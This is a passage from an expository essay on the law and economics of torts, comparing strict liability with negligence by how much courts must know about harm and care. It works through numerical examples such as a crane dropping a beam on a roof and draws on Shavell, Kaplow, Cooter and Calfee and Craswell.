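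Legal systems differ in which of these losses they count. In Shavell's 2002 account, French courts allow the widest range, German courts a narrower one, and awards are highest in the United States. When an accident kills a young child, Anglo-American courts usually base the award on the financial support the parents would have received later in life, which is often nothing. The parents' grief ordinarily doesn't count. The court can easily observe the child's death but has no price for it, and the award may be close to zero. Shavell wonders whether toy manufacturers have enough reason to prevent fatal accidents.

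A lost chance of recovery raises the problems of both value and cause. Suppose a chemical leak makes an existing illness harder to treat, a patient's chance of recovery falls from 40% to 25%, and the patient dies. Of every hundred patients in that position, 75 die, and 15 of those would have lived without the leak. The probability that the leak caused this death is therefore 20%. Under the 50% threshold the family receives nothing, and under proportional liability it receives a fifth of what the court thinks a life is worth. To calculate the 20%, the court needs both recovery rates, including the 40% rate for treatment unaffected by the leak, which this patient never received.

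### How optimal care comes back

A strict-liability court may also have to decide how someone ought to have behaved. The defence of contributory negligence, for example, depends on whether the victim took due care, and Shavell concedes in the 2005 survey that in accidents between two active parties, a court has to calculate optimal care for at least one of them under any of the rules.

Shavell's example is a lawn mower that throws up stones. The court must decide whether users should wear safety glasses, and then find out whether this user avoided the stony parts of the lawn. Courts usually don't ask whether she mowed too often, just as they don't ask whether an injurer drove too many miles.

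A court can avoid these questions by refusing the defence, as the traditional American rule did for abnormally dangerous activities. Sykes explains that under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, careless victims still recovered in full unless they had knowingly and unreasonably accepted the risk. More recently, several courts have reduced the award by the victim's share of responsibility. It is hard to see how a court could set that share without some view of how the injurer behaved. If it can't, strict liability also loses the one informational advantage Shavell thought it kept in these cases, which is that the court need not observe the injurer's care.

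The victim's behaviour after the accident also matters, even if she could have done nothing to prevent the accident. In another of Shavell's examples, telephone workers knock a pole through the roof of a house. If the owner spends 10 on moving his belongings out of the attic before it rains, his other losses are 100. If he leaves them there, he loses 150. The right award is 110 in both cases, which is the loss after sensible precautions plus their cost. If the court awarded a careless owner the 150 he actually lost, he would have no reason to move his belongings. So a court can't set the right award just by observing the harm, even in one-sided accidents, where Shavell's claim seemed strongest. Anglo-American and French courts likewise exclude losses that the victim could reasonably have avoided.

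The court must also decide whether strict liability applies. The *Restatement* lists six factors that make an activity abnormally dangerous, including whether reasonable care could remove the risk, whether the place is appropriate, and how the activity's value compares with its dangers. In the Chicago case, the district judge thought that careful handling could not eliminate the risk of a spill, while Posner thought it could make the risk negligible, so that negligence was enough. To choose between these views, a court has to know how often tank cars leak when everybody takes due care. The location factor raises a similar problem, and Sykes asks why courts that can tell whether a location is inappropriate could not also tell whether choosing it was negligent.

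This last requirement is less burdensome than the others because it doesn't recur with every accident. Once courts have ruled that blasting falls under strict liability, later courts don't have to repeat the analysis each time blasting cracks a wall.

### Harms that nobody pays for

All of this assumes that injurers pay for the harm they do. Some don't, because a driver flees, a pollutant can't be traced, or a victim thinks a suit would cost too much. If only a fraction q of harms lead to payment and the award equals the harm h, the injurer expects to pay only qh per harm. To correct this, the court has to award h/q.

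If q is 10% and the harm is 1,000, the court should award 10,000. The injurer then pays 10,000 for one harm in ten, an average of 1,000 per harm. Without the multiplier, a building firm that took no care would have a 10% chance of dropping the beam and, if it did, a 10% chance of having to pay the 1,000. It would expect to pay only 10 per lift, so it wouldn't spend even 20 on checking its cables.

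The multiplication is easy, but the court can't observe q directly because it sees only the harms that people bring to it. If it has heard five claims for broken roofs, it can't tell whether there were five broken roofs or fifty. If it believes that q is 20% when it is really 10%, its award will be half of what it should be. q also varies by type of accident, since a hit-and-run driver is harder to find than a crane's owner, and an injurer can lower q by hiding what happened.

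The award also changes q, the share of victims who sue. Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, stresses that plaintiffs sue when they expect to recover more than a suit costs them, so anything that changes awards also changes how many people sue. Suppose the harm is 1,000, and one victim in ten sues when the award is 1,000 but four in ten sue when it is 10,000. With the larger award, the injurer would expect to pay 4,000 for a harm of 1,000. The court has to find an award d at which q(d) × d = h. An award of 4,000 would be right if it led one victim in four to sue. So the court needs to know how victims would respond to awards it hasn't made.

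Shavell's account of practice suggests that courts seldom attempt this. American courts sometimes award more than the loss, but mainly to punish malicious or outrageous conduct, and such awards matter much less in other countries. An ordinary award gives the right incentive only if q is close to 100%.

### How exact the award has to be

In many cases a court doesn't need to measure each loss exactly. Kaplow and Shavell (1996) argue in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages* that what society gains from accurate awards depends on what the injurer knew when choosing how much care to take. A driver doesn't know whether the next pedestrian is a surgeon or a pensioner, so he can only base his level of care on the average loss.

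In Shavell's example, an injurer who takes no care has a 10% chance of causing an accident. The loss is 100 in 80% of accidents and 500 in the other 20%, so it averages 180. If courts measure each loss exactly, the careless injurer expects to pay 10% × (80% × 100 + 20% × 500) = 18. If they award 180 every time, he expects to pay 10% × 180, which is also 18. Under both systems he takes care if it costs less than 18. In the accident model, if H is the uncertain loss and E[H] its average, he minimises x + p(x)E[H] either way, so he chooses the same x. The same is true if courts misjudge individual losses but their errors average zero.

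To influence drivers, a court doesn't need to work out what a particular victim would have earned over the rest of her life. Kaplow calls that kind of accuracy a pure waste in some important settings, although he allows that victims who dislike risk benefit from an award that matches their own loss. Litigants still pay for accuracy. A victim who spends 50 to prove that she lost 500 rather than 180 comes out 270 ahead, but her proof doesn't make drivers any more careful. Kaplow suggests that a tribunal might do better to commit to ignoring some truthful evidence.

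The result fails when the injurer can foresee the individual loss. Suppose the figures are the same, but the injurer can see beforehand which victims stand to lose 500, and care that removes the risk costs 30. Care is worth taking for those victims, whose expected loss is 50, but not for the others, whose expected loss is 10. With exact awards, the injurer takes care only for the high-loss victims. Over a hundred occasions he spends 600 on care for those twenty and does 800 of expected harm to the other eighty, for a total of 1,400. With a flat award of 180, he expects to pay only 18 each time, so he never takes care, and the total is 1,800. If care cost 15, the flat award would lead him to take it for everybody, which would be a waste for the eighty. Kaplow likewise argues that when injurers can foresee exactly how much harm they will do, a more accurate award improves their behaviour, and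 courts should pay for accuracy until it costs more than it gains.

Kaplow and Shavell add that accurate awards give injurers who don't know the risks a reason to learn about them before they act. Under a flat award, the crane firm gains nothing by finding out what is under the roof.

The average must also fit the particular injurer. A firm that works only among expensive houses will pay too little if the court uses the average for the whole country. Very large losses must count too. If the court capped every award at 100, the injurer in Shavell's example would expect to pay 10 instead of 18. *On the Incentive Effects of Damage Averaging in Tort Law* (Friehe, 2007) shows that, even when victims can also take care, there is an average measure of damages that leads to efficient care.

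Shavell thinks courts can usually establish the actual harm more easily than the average, and this is plainly true of a damaged roof with an invoice. Averages help most with lost earnings, where each person's future is uncertain but good statistics exist, and less with pain. A court can award the same sum from a table for every broken leg, and Shavell recommends something similar for small non-monetary losses, but nobody can check that sum against a market price. Errors in individual awards are harmless only if the average is correct, and for pain the average itself is in doubt.

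### A window, a toxin and a million kettles

Shavell's claim best fits a case like a broken window. A ball goes through the window, and the glazier charges 200 to fix it. The window was whole that morning, several people saw the ball, and the owner knows whom to ask for the money, so a strict-liability court needs to know almost nothing else.

Harm from a slow-acting toxin is much harder to measure. Suppose a factory releases a solvent that can cause cancer twenty years later. Doctors would expect 40 cases in the surrounding town without the factory, and they find 50. The best guess is that the factory caused ten, but chance alone would produce 50 or more cases about 7% of the time. If that guess is right, there is a 20% chance that the factory caused any given patient's cancer, so under the 50% threshold it pays nothing. If it had caused 60 extra cases, for a total of 100, it would pay for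 all 100. Under proportional liability, the factory in the 50-case example pays a fifth of each patient's loss, about the cost of ten cases in total, and the court doesn't have to identify which ten it caused.

Differences in the patients' losses also matter little, because the factory couldn't have known who would fall ill. The court does need to know the cancer rates with and without the solvent. A negligence court that considers a single untaken precaution also needs two probabilities, so strict liability saves this court only from asking what a cleaner process would have cost and whether the factory used one. If two factories released the solvent, the court also has to know how much each released, which is a fact about conduct. One of them may have closed by then, but that is a problem of collecting payment rather than measuring harm.

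Suppose a water company changes its treatment process and the new water wears out kettles a little sooner, costing each of a million households $2. The total loss is $2 million, but hardly anybody will notice, and nobody will go to court over $2. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, Economic Analysis of*, list small harms to many victims, and harms that people don't know about, such as those from an invisible carcinogen, among the reasons victims fail to reach bargains with those who harm them. The same obstacles keep victims from suing.

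The multiplier doesn't help here. If ten households sued, q would be one in 100,000 and each of the ten would receive 200,000 for a kettle, which would lead all the other households to sue too. A single suit on behalf of all the households works better, because the company then pays 2 million once and the court doesn't need a multiplier. The court must know that the water shortened the life of the kettles, and by how much, which requires comparing them with kettles in a town where the water stayed the same. It doesn't need to know what any particular household lost.

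## What follows when the court gets it wrong

Courts will misjudge both care and harm, so counting the facts each rule makes them find isn't enough. The errors that matter are those injurers expect and act on when choosing how much care to take. In the crane example, strict liability and negligence are vulnerable to different errors.

### Awards that are too low or too high

Suppose courts always award 600 for a broken roof that costs the neighbour 1,000, and builders know it. Under strict liability, the firm's expected cost, counting both care and damages, is 60 if it takes no care, 56 if it only checks the cables and 62 if it also rigs the second line. It therefore only checks the cables, so its spending on care falls from 50 to 20 and the total cost to society rises from 70 to 80.

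Under negligence, the court sets due care correctly at 50 but undervalues every roof by 40%. Complying costs the firm 50, checking only the cables would cost 56, and doing nothing would cost 60, so the firm still rigs the second line.

The second line costs 30 and prevents four falls in a hundred lifts, so a strictly liable firm buys it only if a fall costs the firm at least 750. The watching crew costs 50 and prevents one fall in a hundred, so the firm hires it only if a fall costs more than 5,000. Strict liability therefore leads the firm to spend 50 on care for any award between 750 and 5,000. Negligence leads it to spend 50 for any award above 500, however large, because below 500 doing nothing is cheaper than complying.

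The range for strict liability is wide partly because the table gives the firm only four choices. Suppose the firm could also spend 45, by skipping a final inspection of the second line, for a 2.6% chance of a fall, or 55, by inspecting it twice, for a 1.8% chance. It would then stay at 50 only for awards between about 833 and 2,500. If care can vary continuously, any consistent error in the award changes how much care the firm takes. Schäfer and Müller-Langer state the general result that, under strict liability, awards below the harm always lead to too little care and awards above it always lead to too much. The error has to be consistent, because errors that average out don't matter when the injurer couldn't foresee the individual loss.

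Negligence tolerates more error because the amount an injurer pays drops sharply once it meets the standard. A firm that spends just under 50 on care also pays for the two roofs in a hundred that it breaks, about 70 in total. A firm that spends 50 pays only the 50. The difference of 20 is p(x\*)h, the harm that remains when care is optimal. With awards of 600, the second line prevents four falls in a hundred, which saves the firm 24 in expected damages, less than the line's price of 30. But it also frees the firm from paying for the two remaining falls, which saves another 12, so the total saving of 36 exceeds the price. Awards that are too high don't affect a firm that meets the standard, because the firm never pays them.

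The same arithmetic applies if awards are correct but injurers often escape paying. A firm that expects to pay the full 1,000 for only six broken roofs in ten has the same incentive to take care as one that expects to pay 600 for every roof. So if the court sets the right standard, negligence keeps care at 50 as long as careless firms pay for more than half the roofs they break.

Awards can also be too high. Schäfer and Müller-Langer describe an accountant who fails to notice that a company has overvalued its real estate. The company's shares then trade at too high a price, so buyers lose money and sellers gain. If the accountant has to compensate all the buyers, he pays much more than society lost. Under strict liability, accountants would therefore check too much. Under a precise negligence standard, an accountant who did the required checks would owe nothing, however large the claims.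 For such reasons, Schäfer and Müller-Langer call negligence "the more robust system".

### Standards that are too low or too high

Negligence is robust in this way only if the court has set the standard correctly. Under strict liability, the court doesn't set a standard, so it can't make that mistake.

If the court sets due care at 20, the firm spends 20 checking its cables and owes nothing for the roofs it breaks. It has no reason to rig the second line, so the total cost to society is 80, the same as with the award of 600 under strict liability.

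Now suppose the court demands a third line, which costs another 15 and lowers the chance of a fall from 2% to 1.5%. Due care now costs 65, although the third line reduces expected harm by only 5. The firm could ignore the court, keep spending 50 and pay for the 2% of roofs that it breaks, at an expected cost of 70. Complying costs it only 65, so it complies, and the total cost, including 15 in expected harm, is again 80.

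If the court goes further and demands the watching crew, due care costs 100. Ignoring the court still costs the firm 70, so the firm doesn't comply. Whenever a beam falls, the court finds the firm negligent and the firm pays. Negligence then works like strict liability, and the firm takes optimal care. A court that overshoots slightly can therefore do more damage than one that overshoots by a lot. The firm stops complying once due care costs more than 70, the lowest possible total cost.

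Errors in the standard also make the firm's care depend on errors in the award, which negligence otherwise prevents. If due care is 65 and the award is 600, complying costs the firm 65, while spending 20 to check its cables costs 56 including expected damages, so it only checks its cables. If due care is 100 and the award is 3,000, the firm meets the excessive standard, because spending 50 on care would cost it 110 in all.

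### Cooter's prices and sanctions

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the economist and legal scholar Robert Cooter turned this contrast into advice for lawmakers. He defines a price as money that people pay for doing something permitted, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something forbidden. He treats strict liability as a price and negligence as a sanction.

A sanction divides behaviour into permitted and forbidden zones, and the cost to the person jumps at the line between them. In the magazine *Regulation*'s 1985 summary of his argument, a typical sanction is more than enough to deter most people, so few would change their behaviour if it became somewhat larger or more frequent. They do respond when the line moves. A price has no such jump, so people weigh a little more of the activity against a little more cost, and many adjust when the price changes. Likewise, the crane firm under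 negligence ignores a cut in the award from 1,000 to 600 but follows the standard down from 50 to 20, while under strict liability the cut alone changes what it does.

Lawmakers who use sanctions therefore have to set the right standard of behaviour, and those who use prices have to measure the harm correctly. Cooter recommends a sanction when officials know how people in general ought to behave but can't measure the harm in particular cases, and a price when they can measure the harm but don't know what behaviour is optimal. If officials can learn both at some expense, they should compare the cost of getting each right.

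A sanction makes sense for the buggy without lights because a legislature can be confident that lamps are worth their price, while courts would struggle to value the injuries from each collision. Blasting is better suited to a price because a court can use the repair bill to value a cracked wall, and the blasting firm knows far more than a judge about how to lay a charge.

Shavell compares the rules by how many facts a court needs, but Cooter's advice implies that the choice also depends on which fact the court must get right. A court that is good at judging conduct and bad at valuing injuries may therefore do better with negligence, even though negligence requires it to determine more facts.

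Negligence is a weak example of a sanction, though. Cooter observes that a price usually varies with the harm and not with the person's state of mind, while a sanction often does the reverse. Damages for negligence vary with the harm, as a price would, and nobody sets them at a level meant to deter. The firm with the old crane, for which the second line would have cost 70, broke the standard and paid damages. Injurers will treat a standard as a prohibition only if complying is clearly cheaper for them than paying damages.

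### Standards that injurers can't predict

Cooter's advice also assumes that injurers know how much care the law requires. In practice the legal standard is often only "reasonable care", and a builder planning a lift has to guess how a judge will interpret that. The judge may be wrong about which precautions were worth taking or about what the builder did. Fagart and Fluet (2007), in *Liability Insurance under the Negligence Rule*, separate these two kinds of error and point out that a court also has to decide how strong the evidence must be before it finds negligence. A court can set the right standard of care and still reach many wrong verdicts because it requires too much or too little proof.

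Calfee and Craswell (1984), *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*, and Craswell and Calfee (1986), *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, are the standard works on how injurers respond to this uncertainty. A working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985), *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, sets out the mathematics. It shows that uncertainty has two opposing effects on injurers. A careless injurer may escape liability, which weakens the reason to take care. But extra care also improves the chance of paying nothing, which gives injurers a reason to take more care than is worthwhile.

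The table shows the crane firm under two kinds of uncertainty, when the award is the correct 1,000. With slight disagreement, a third of judges require 45, a third 50 and a third 55. With wide disagreement, 40% excuse everybody, 20% require 50 and 40% require 100. In both cases the average standard is 50 and the errors are symmetric around it.

| Spending on care | Expected harm | Firm's bill, slight disagreement | Firm's bill, wide disagreement |
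|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 20 | 60 | 80 | 56 |
| 45 | 26 | 62.3 | 60.6 |
| 50 | 20 | 56.7 | 58 |
| 55 | 18 | 55 | 62.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

When judges disagree slightly, the firm spends 55. The second inspection costs 5 and prevents only 2 of expected harm, but it also removes a one-in-three chance of paying for the roofs that still break. When judges disagree widely, the firm spends 20, because rigging the second line wouldn't satisfy the strictest judges and the most lenient judges would excuse the firm without it.

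Let H(x) be the probability that a court finds care of x insufficient. The injurer minimises x + H(x)p(x)h. At optimal care, x\*, one more unit of spending prevents exactly one unit of expected harm, but the injurer would have paid for that harm only with probability H(x\*), so it loses 1 − H(x\*) on the unit. The extra spending also makes the injurer less likely to have to pay for the harm that remains, which is worth −H′(x\*)p(x\*)h. The injurer has a reason to take more than optimal care if this gain is larger than the loss, and less if it is smaller.

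Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, concludes that injurers will usually take too much care unless judges' views vary a great deal. He adds that because suing is expensive, extra care may lower victims' chances of winning so far that they don't sue, which makes the extra care still more attractive. The result changes if injurers can't adjust their care by degrees. Suppose the firm must take either optimal care or none, and courts wrongly condemn 20% of careful firms and wrongly excuse 30% of careless ones. Care then costs the firm 54 and carelessness costs 70, compared with 50 and 100 when courts make no mistakes. Other economists have developed this version, in which both kinds of error weaken the reason to comply.

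Uncertainty about the standard also removes most of the protection against wrong awards. If judges disagree widely and the award is 600, the firm's cheapest choice is to take no care, which costs it 36. Under strict liability, the same award would still lead it to check its cables. If judges disagree just as widely and the award is 10,000, the firm would spend 100 on care. This fits Schäfer and Müller-Langer's finding that, when the standard is uncertain, a large enough excess in the award must lead to too much care.

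A wrong award can even correct for an uncertain standard. When judges disagree slightly, an award of 600 brings the firm's spending back from 55 to 50. Tripling the award would leave spending at 55, even though that is the usual advice when an injurer pays for only a third of its accidents, as a firm that spends 50 does. Calfee and Craswell show that the usual multiplier works only if a liable injurer pays just for the harm beyond what the standard allows. Otherwise the right multiplier is always smaller, and it can be less than one.

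Courts could instead announce a lower standard to offset too much care, or a higher one to offset too little. To choose how far to move it, a court would have to know how judges' verdicts vary, which is harder to find out than anything on Shavell's list. Calfee and Craswell describe a scheme that doesn't require this knowledge. Injurers who fall short of the standard would pay for the extra harm they are expected to cause, and those who exceed it would receive money for the harm they are expected to prevent. Incentives would then be the same wherever the court set the standard, because the scheme amounts to strict liability plus a fixed payment. But every builder who lifted a beam would have to go to court, even if the beam never fell.

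Uncertainty costs injurers money even if it doesn't change their care very much. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that large companies will therefore accept less favourable rules if they are clear. When judges disagree slightly, the crane firm pays 55, so it would prefer a clear standard of 54, even though that is more than optimal care.

There is little evidence about which of these effects is common. Schwartz thought the lack of data on courts' errors, and on how injurers respond to them, greatly reduced the practical value of the analysis. *Probabilistic Compliance*, a later article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, still describes the ambiguous result about uncertain standards as largely undeveloped.

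### Paying only for the harm that care would have prevented

The jump at the standard also depends on how much a negligent injurer has to pay. In the examples so far, a negligent firm pays for every roof it breaks, avoidable or not. Grady objected to this assumption in his 1983 article, and Kahan's *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule* (1989) analyzes the alternative, in which the firm pays only for the damage that due care would have prevented.

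Kahan's example is a cricket ground that needs a ten-foot fence. If the owner builds the fence an inch too low, he should pay for harm done by balls that pass through the missing inch, but not for harm done by balls that clear ten feet, because the proper fence wouldn't have stopped those either. His liability is therefore close to zero for a small shortfall and grows as the fence gets lower.

In the same way, a crane firm that spends just under 50 on care pays almost nothing more, so the jump disappears. The firm still spends 50 if the court makes no mistakes. The table shows how much it spends when the court makes each of several mistakes, one at a time.

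| Court's mistake | Strict liability | Negligence, paying for all harm | Negligence, paying only for avoidable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award of 600 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Award of 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Due care of 20 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Due care of 65 | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| Due care of 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Visscher (2011), in *Wrongfulness as a Necessary Cause of the Losses*, uses this argument against the claim that negligence copes better with low awards. If the firm pays only for avoidable harm, an award of 600 leads to the same inadequate care under both rules. A firm that falls short of the standard pays a fixed amount less under negligence than under strict liability, and this fixed difference doesn't change which level of care is cheapest. In the example, the lowest award that keeps care at 50 rises from 500 to 750, the same as under strict liability.

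So negligence no longer protects against awards that are too low, but it still protects against awards that are too high, since a firm that meets the standard pays nothing. It also now gives some protection against standards that are too high. If due care is set at 65, a firm that spends the optimal 50 owes damages only for the falls that the third line would have prevented, which adds 5 to its costs. Its total of 55 is less than the 65 that compliance would cost, so it takes optimal care. A standard that is too low is as harmful as before.

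Calfee and Craswell prove that when injurers pay only for the extra harm, uncertain standards lead only to too little care. When judges disagree slightly, the crane firm would spend 45 under this rule instead of 55.

The robustness of negligence therefore depends partly on how courts treat causation. Visscher examined Dutch, Belgian and German law and concluded that courts there hold negligent injurers liable only for harm that due care would have prevented. He criticizes economists for mentioning this point and then continuing to use the model with the jump. Schwartz thinks courts' approach depends on the accident. Anyone can tell whether a ball would have cleared a ten-foot fence, but nobody can say for certain whether a pedestrian would have escaped injury if a speeding car had been travelling at the proper speed. In cases like the pedestrian's, he suggests, courts often ignore the question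 and make the driver pay for everything. If he is right, negligence is most robust to low awards where courts can't separate avoidable accidents from unavoidable ones and so hold negligent injurers liable for both.

A court that does try, and gets the probabilities right, can still weaken the standard. A fallen beam is more like the pedestrian than the cricket ball. If the firm only checked its cables, due care would have prevented four in six of its accidents. Due care would therefore probably have prevented any one of them, so the firm pays for all six. If the firm spent 45, it breaks 26 roofs in a thousand lifts instead of 20. Due care would have prevented only 6 of the 26, or 23%, so a court that applies the usual standard of proof never makes this firm pay, and the firm saves 5 by falling short of due care.

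*An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability under the Negligence Rule* argues that the requirement can be hard to meet and so may fail to discourage negligence. It proposes asking instead whether the harm would have happened if the injurer hadn't engaged in the activity at all. A firm that hadn't lifted the beam wouldn't have broken the roof, so a negligent firm would again pay for every roof it broke. The court would have one less difficult fact to find, and the negligence rule would again keep care at 50 when awards are too low. But firms would also again obey standards that are slightly too high.

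## Whose knowledge each rule uses

Under strict liability, the building firm uses what it knows about its crane, its crew and the weather to decide whether a second line is worth 30. Strict liability leaves the injurer to weigh care against risk, which helps only if the injurer can do that well and has a reason to act on the answer.

### Choosing who does the weighing

A court that applies the Hand formula compares the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a test that leaves this comparison to the parties. The court decides only which party was in the best position to make the comparison and act on the result. That party, which they call the cheapest cost avoider, bears the loss.

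They arrived at the test by reversing the Hand formula, so that the injurer pays unless the victim could have avoided the accident for less than the accident cost. If everybody foresaw everything, the two formulas would prevent the same accidents and differ only in who bears the losses that aren't worth preventing. So the choice between them has to depend on how each works when people don't foresee everything.

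The crane case is easy for the court because the firm knows how often beams slip and can rig a line. But the party who knows most can't always act. Suppose the neighbour has noticed that gusts funnel through her courtyard on certain afternoons. She can't stop the crane, so the court has to compare her better knowledge with the firm's better control. Calabresi and Hirschoff accept that such cases require this kind of comparison.

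The court must still think about care under this test, because it needs to know roughly what each side could have done. Rough knowledge is often enough. In one of their examples, the injurer could avoid a $100 accident for $5 and the victim could avoid it for $50. A court doesn't need exact figures to see that the injurer should act. If the costs were $45 and $50, the court might well pick the wrong party, but the mistake would waste only $5.

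### Care that nobody sees and lifts that nobody counts

The injurer's knowledge is most useful where the court has none. The crane operator's pauses in the wind go unrecorded, for example, so only strict liability gives the firm a reason to order them. Shavell extends this point to any part of the injurer's behaviour that a court can't observe, or whose best level it can't calculate.

The most important example is the activity level. Suppose a particular lift is worth 60 to the firm because it saves taking the beam round by road. Under negligence the lift costs the firm 50 in care, so the firm goes ahead. Under strict liability it costs the firm 70, including 20 in expected damages, so the firm uses the road. The lift costs society 70 under either rule, so under negligence the firm makes a lift that loses 10 overall.

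A strictly liable firm adds lifts until the last one is worth only x\* + p(x\*)h to it, while a firm under negligence continues until the last one is worth only x\*. Suppose the firm could make six lifts in a month, worth 120, 90, 75, 60, 55 and 40. It makes three under strict liability and five under negligence, and the extra two produce a combined loss of 25 once expected harm is counted. A negligence court couldn't identify those two lifts, because only the firm knows what each lift is worth to it.

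Victims choose activity levels too. A neighbour who always receives full compensation may put up more glass under the crane's path. Shavell showed that no liability rule based only on the two parties' care gives both of them the right activity level. Strict liability is better when limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's, and negligence is better in the opposite case. Lawmakers therefore need to know whose activity it matters more to limit, at least for broad types of accident.

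In theory, having the firm pay the 1,000 to the state and the neighbour bear her own loss would solve this, because both would face the full cost of what they do. But the neighbour would then have little reason to report the accident. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, argues that this is why victims should collect the money. They usually know who hurt them and often how it happened, and the state would otherwise have to pay to find out.

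### When the injurer knows less than the court

That 2003 chapter also contains a general principle that the less the state knows about the danger of an act, compared with the person doing it, the longer it should wait to step in. If the state can't tell how likely somebody is to step on an exposed live wire, it does better to penalise the injury than the exposure. If the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and the user doesn't, the threat of damages won't deter the user, so the state should ban the product or, if it can do so cheaply, warn people.

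The case for strict liability assumes that the party held liable knows more than the adjudicator, which can easily be false. A small builder with a new type of crane may know much less about falling beams than an inspector with records of thousands of lifts. A builder that underrates the second line will skip it, just as a court that underrates it won't require it, so strict liability helps only if the builder is less likely than the court to underrate it.

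Strict liability at least gives an injurer a reason to find out whether its activity is dangerous. Goeschl and Pfrommer (2015), in *Learning by Negligence*, describe a 1992 result of Shavell's about an injurer who can pay a fixed sum, perhaps for laboratory tests, to learn this. Under strict liability the injurer bears the whole cost of its ignorance, so it buys the information when it is worth buying. Negligence has the same effect only if the court asks what the injurer ought to have found out. If the court judges the injurer by what it actually knew, or by what everybody learned later, the injurer has the wrong incentives to gather information. A negligence court therefore has to know which tests were worth running, as well as which precautions were worth taking.

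Often each side knows something the other doesn't. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with a safety standard that a regulator sets in advance. In the model, each party knows how much harm its own accidents would do, while the regulator knows only the average and must set one standard for everyone.

In the crane example, three firms might work over plastic sheeting worth 400, a glass roof worth 1,000 and a gallery worth 6,000. Their best levels of care are 0, 50 and 100 respectively. A regulator who knows only the average harm, about 2,470, would require 50 from all three, which is too much for the firm over the sheeting and too little for the firm over the gallery. Full liability would lead each firm to choose its own best level.

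In an extension of the model, the harm also depends on a fact that only the regulator knows, such as how toxic a material is. Parties who underestimate that fact take too little care under liability, and a standard can correct for this. Shavell concludes that it is often best to use both liability and a standard. The regulator then sets a lower standard than it would without liability, and the prospect of damages leads the more dangerous parties to take more care than the standard requires.

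### Injurers who escape or can't pay

Good information doesn't help if the injurer won't have to pay. In the 1983 model, a party with assets y, whom victims sue with probability q, behaves as if the harm were q times the smaller of y and the actual harm h. A strictly liable crane firm with assets of 800 still rigs the second line, and so does a richer firm that expects a suit after only eight falls in ten. But a firm in both situations treats a fall as costing 0.8 × 800 = 640, and it only checks its cables.

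Shavell's 2003 chapter shows how much the timing of the penalty matters when injurers are poor. Suppose an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. Its expected harm of 100 exceeds the benefit, so society would be better off without it. If the person pays only when harm occurs, he is deterred only if he has assets of at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 offsets the benefit of 50. If the state fines him 100 for the act itself, he needs assets of only 50.

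The gap widens as the harm becomes rarer. If the act had a 1% chance of causing harm of 10,000, its expected harm would still be 100, but a penalty after the event would deter only people with assets of at least 5,000. With a 0.1% chance of harm of 100,000, it would deter only people with at least 50,000. The fine for the act would still deter anyone with 50.

Negligence doesn't solve this problem, even though the court judges the act, because the court orders payment only after somebody has been hurt. A person whose act was plainly negligent therefore also needs assets of at least 500 for the threat of payment to deter him. The advantage comes from penalising the act whether or not harm follows.

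To regulate behaviour before it causes harm, the state has to know which acts are dangerous. Shavell thinks it is harder to judge behaviour that hasn't hurt anybody than behaviour that has, and he guesses that courts would face at least a thousand times as many cases as they do now if they had to judge both. Regulators limit themselves to what they can judge with some confidence and check easily. They require hotels to install sprinklers, but they don't usually prescribe how much wood a hotel may keep in its basement. Liability covers the rest, at least for those who can pay. A restaurant with few assets installs sprinklers because the regulation requires it, and a richer one also clears away its oily rags because it might be sued. This is why complying with a regulation isn't generally a defence in a lawsuit.

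Injurers can also buy insurance, but then the job of weighing precautions passes to the insurer. A fully insured firm has no financial reason to rig the second line unless its insurer makes that a condition. Lando points out that, under strict liability, an insurer can't just refuse to cover carelessness, because insurance law requires more specific exclusions. It has to list the acts it won't cover, so it must know in advance much of what a negligence court would need to know. If the list would be too long, the insurer can make the firm bear part of each loss, which leaves the firm with some of the risk it wanted to avoid. Under negligence, if everything works well, a firm that takes due care can do without the insurance.

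### When the two sides disagree about the risk

The analysis so far has assumed that somebody has the right figures. For new technologies and rare harms, people may reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, drops the usual assumption that everyone shares one true probability. In his model, injurer and victim agree on the size of the harm and the cost of care but disagree about the probability of harm, p(x).

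Under strict liability, the injurer weighs the cost of care against the risk, so its own view of the risk determines how much care it takes. Under negligence, an injurer who meets the standard leaves the remaining risk with the victim, so Franzoni argues that the court should set the standard by the victim's view. Suppose the crane firm thinks the second line lowers the chance of a fall from 6% to 4%, and the neighbour thinks it lowers the chance to 2%. A strictly liable firm won't buy the line, because it costs 30 and the firm expects it to save only 20. By the neighbour's estimate the line saves 40, so a negligence court using that estimate would require it.

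Franzoni then asks which rule the firm and the neighbour would choose if they could bargain beforehand. The firm expects strict liability to cost it 80. Under negligence, it would pay 50 and the neighbour would bear a risk that she values at 20. If the firm gave her 25 to accept negligence, it would spend 75 in total, and she would consider herself 5 better off. In general, the remaining risk should fall on whoever thinks it smaller. If the firm were the more optimistic side, strict liability with damages above the harm would be better, because the neighbour would value the prospect of a large award more than the firm would expect it to cost.

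The two may only be betting against each other, since they can't both be right. Franzoni therefore checks whether some shared belief would make the bargain good for both. Moving from strict liability to negligence passes this check, because it would benefit both if they shared the neighbour's belief. Raising damages above the harm passes only if it doesn't make the injurer spend too much more on care.

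Franzoni's result is hard to apply because the court would need to know what both sides believed. He assumes that nobody can misrepresent a belief, but after an accident, a neighbour who sues would gain by claiming that she had always thought the second line very effective.

### Whether courts can know enough

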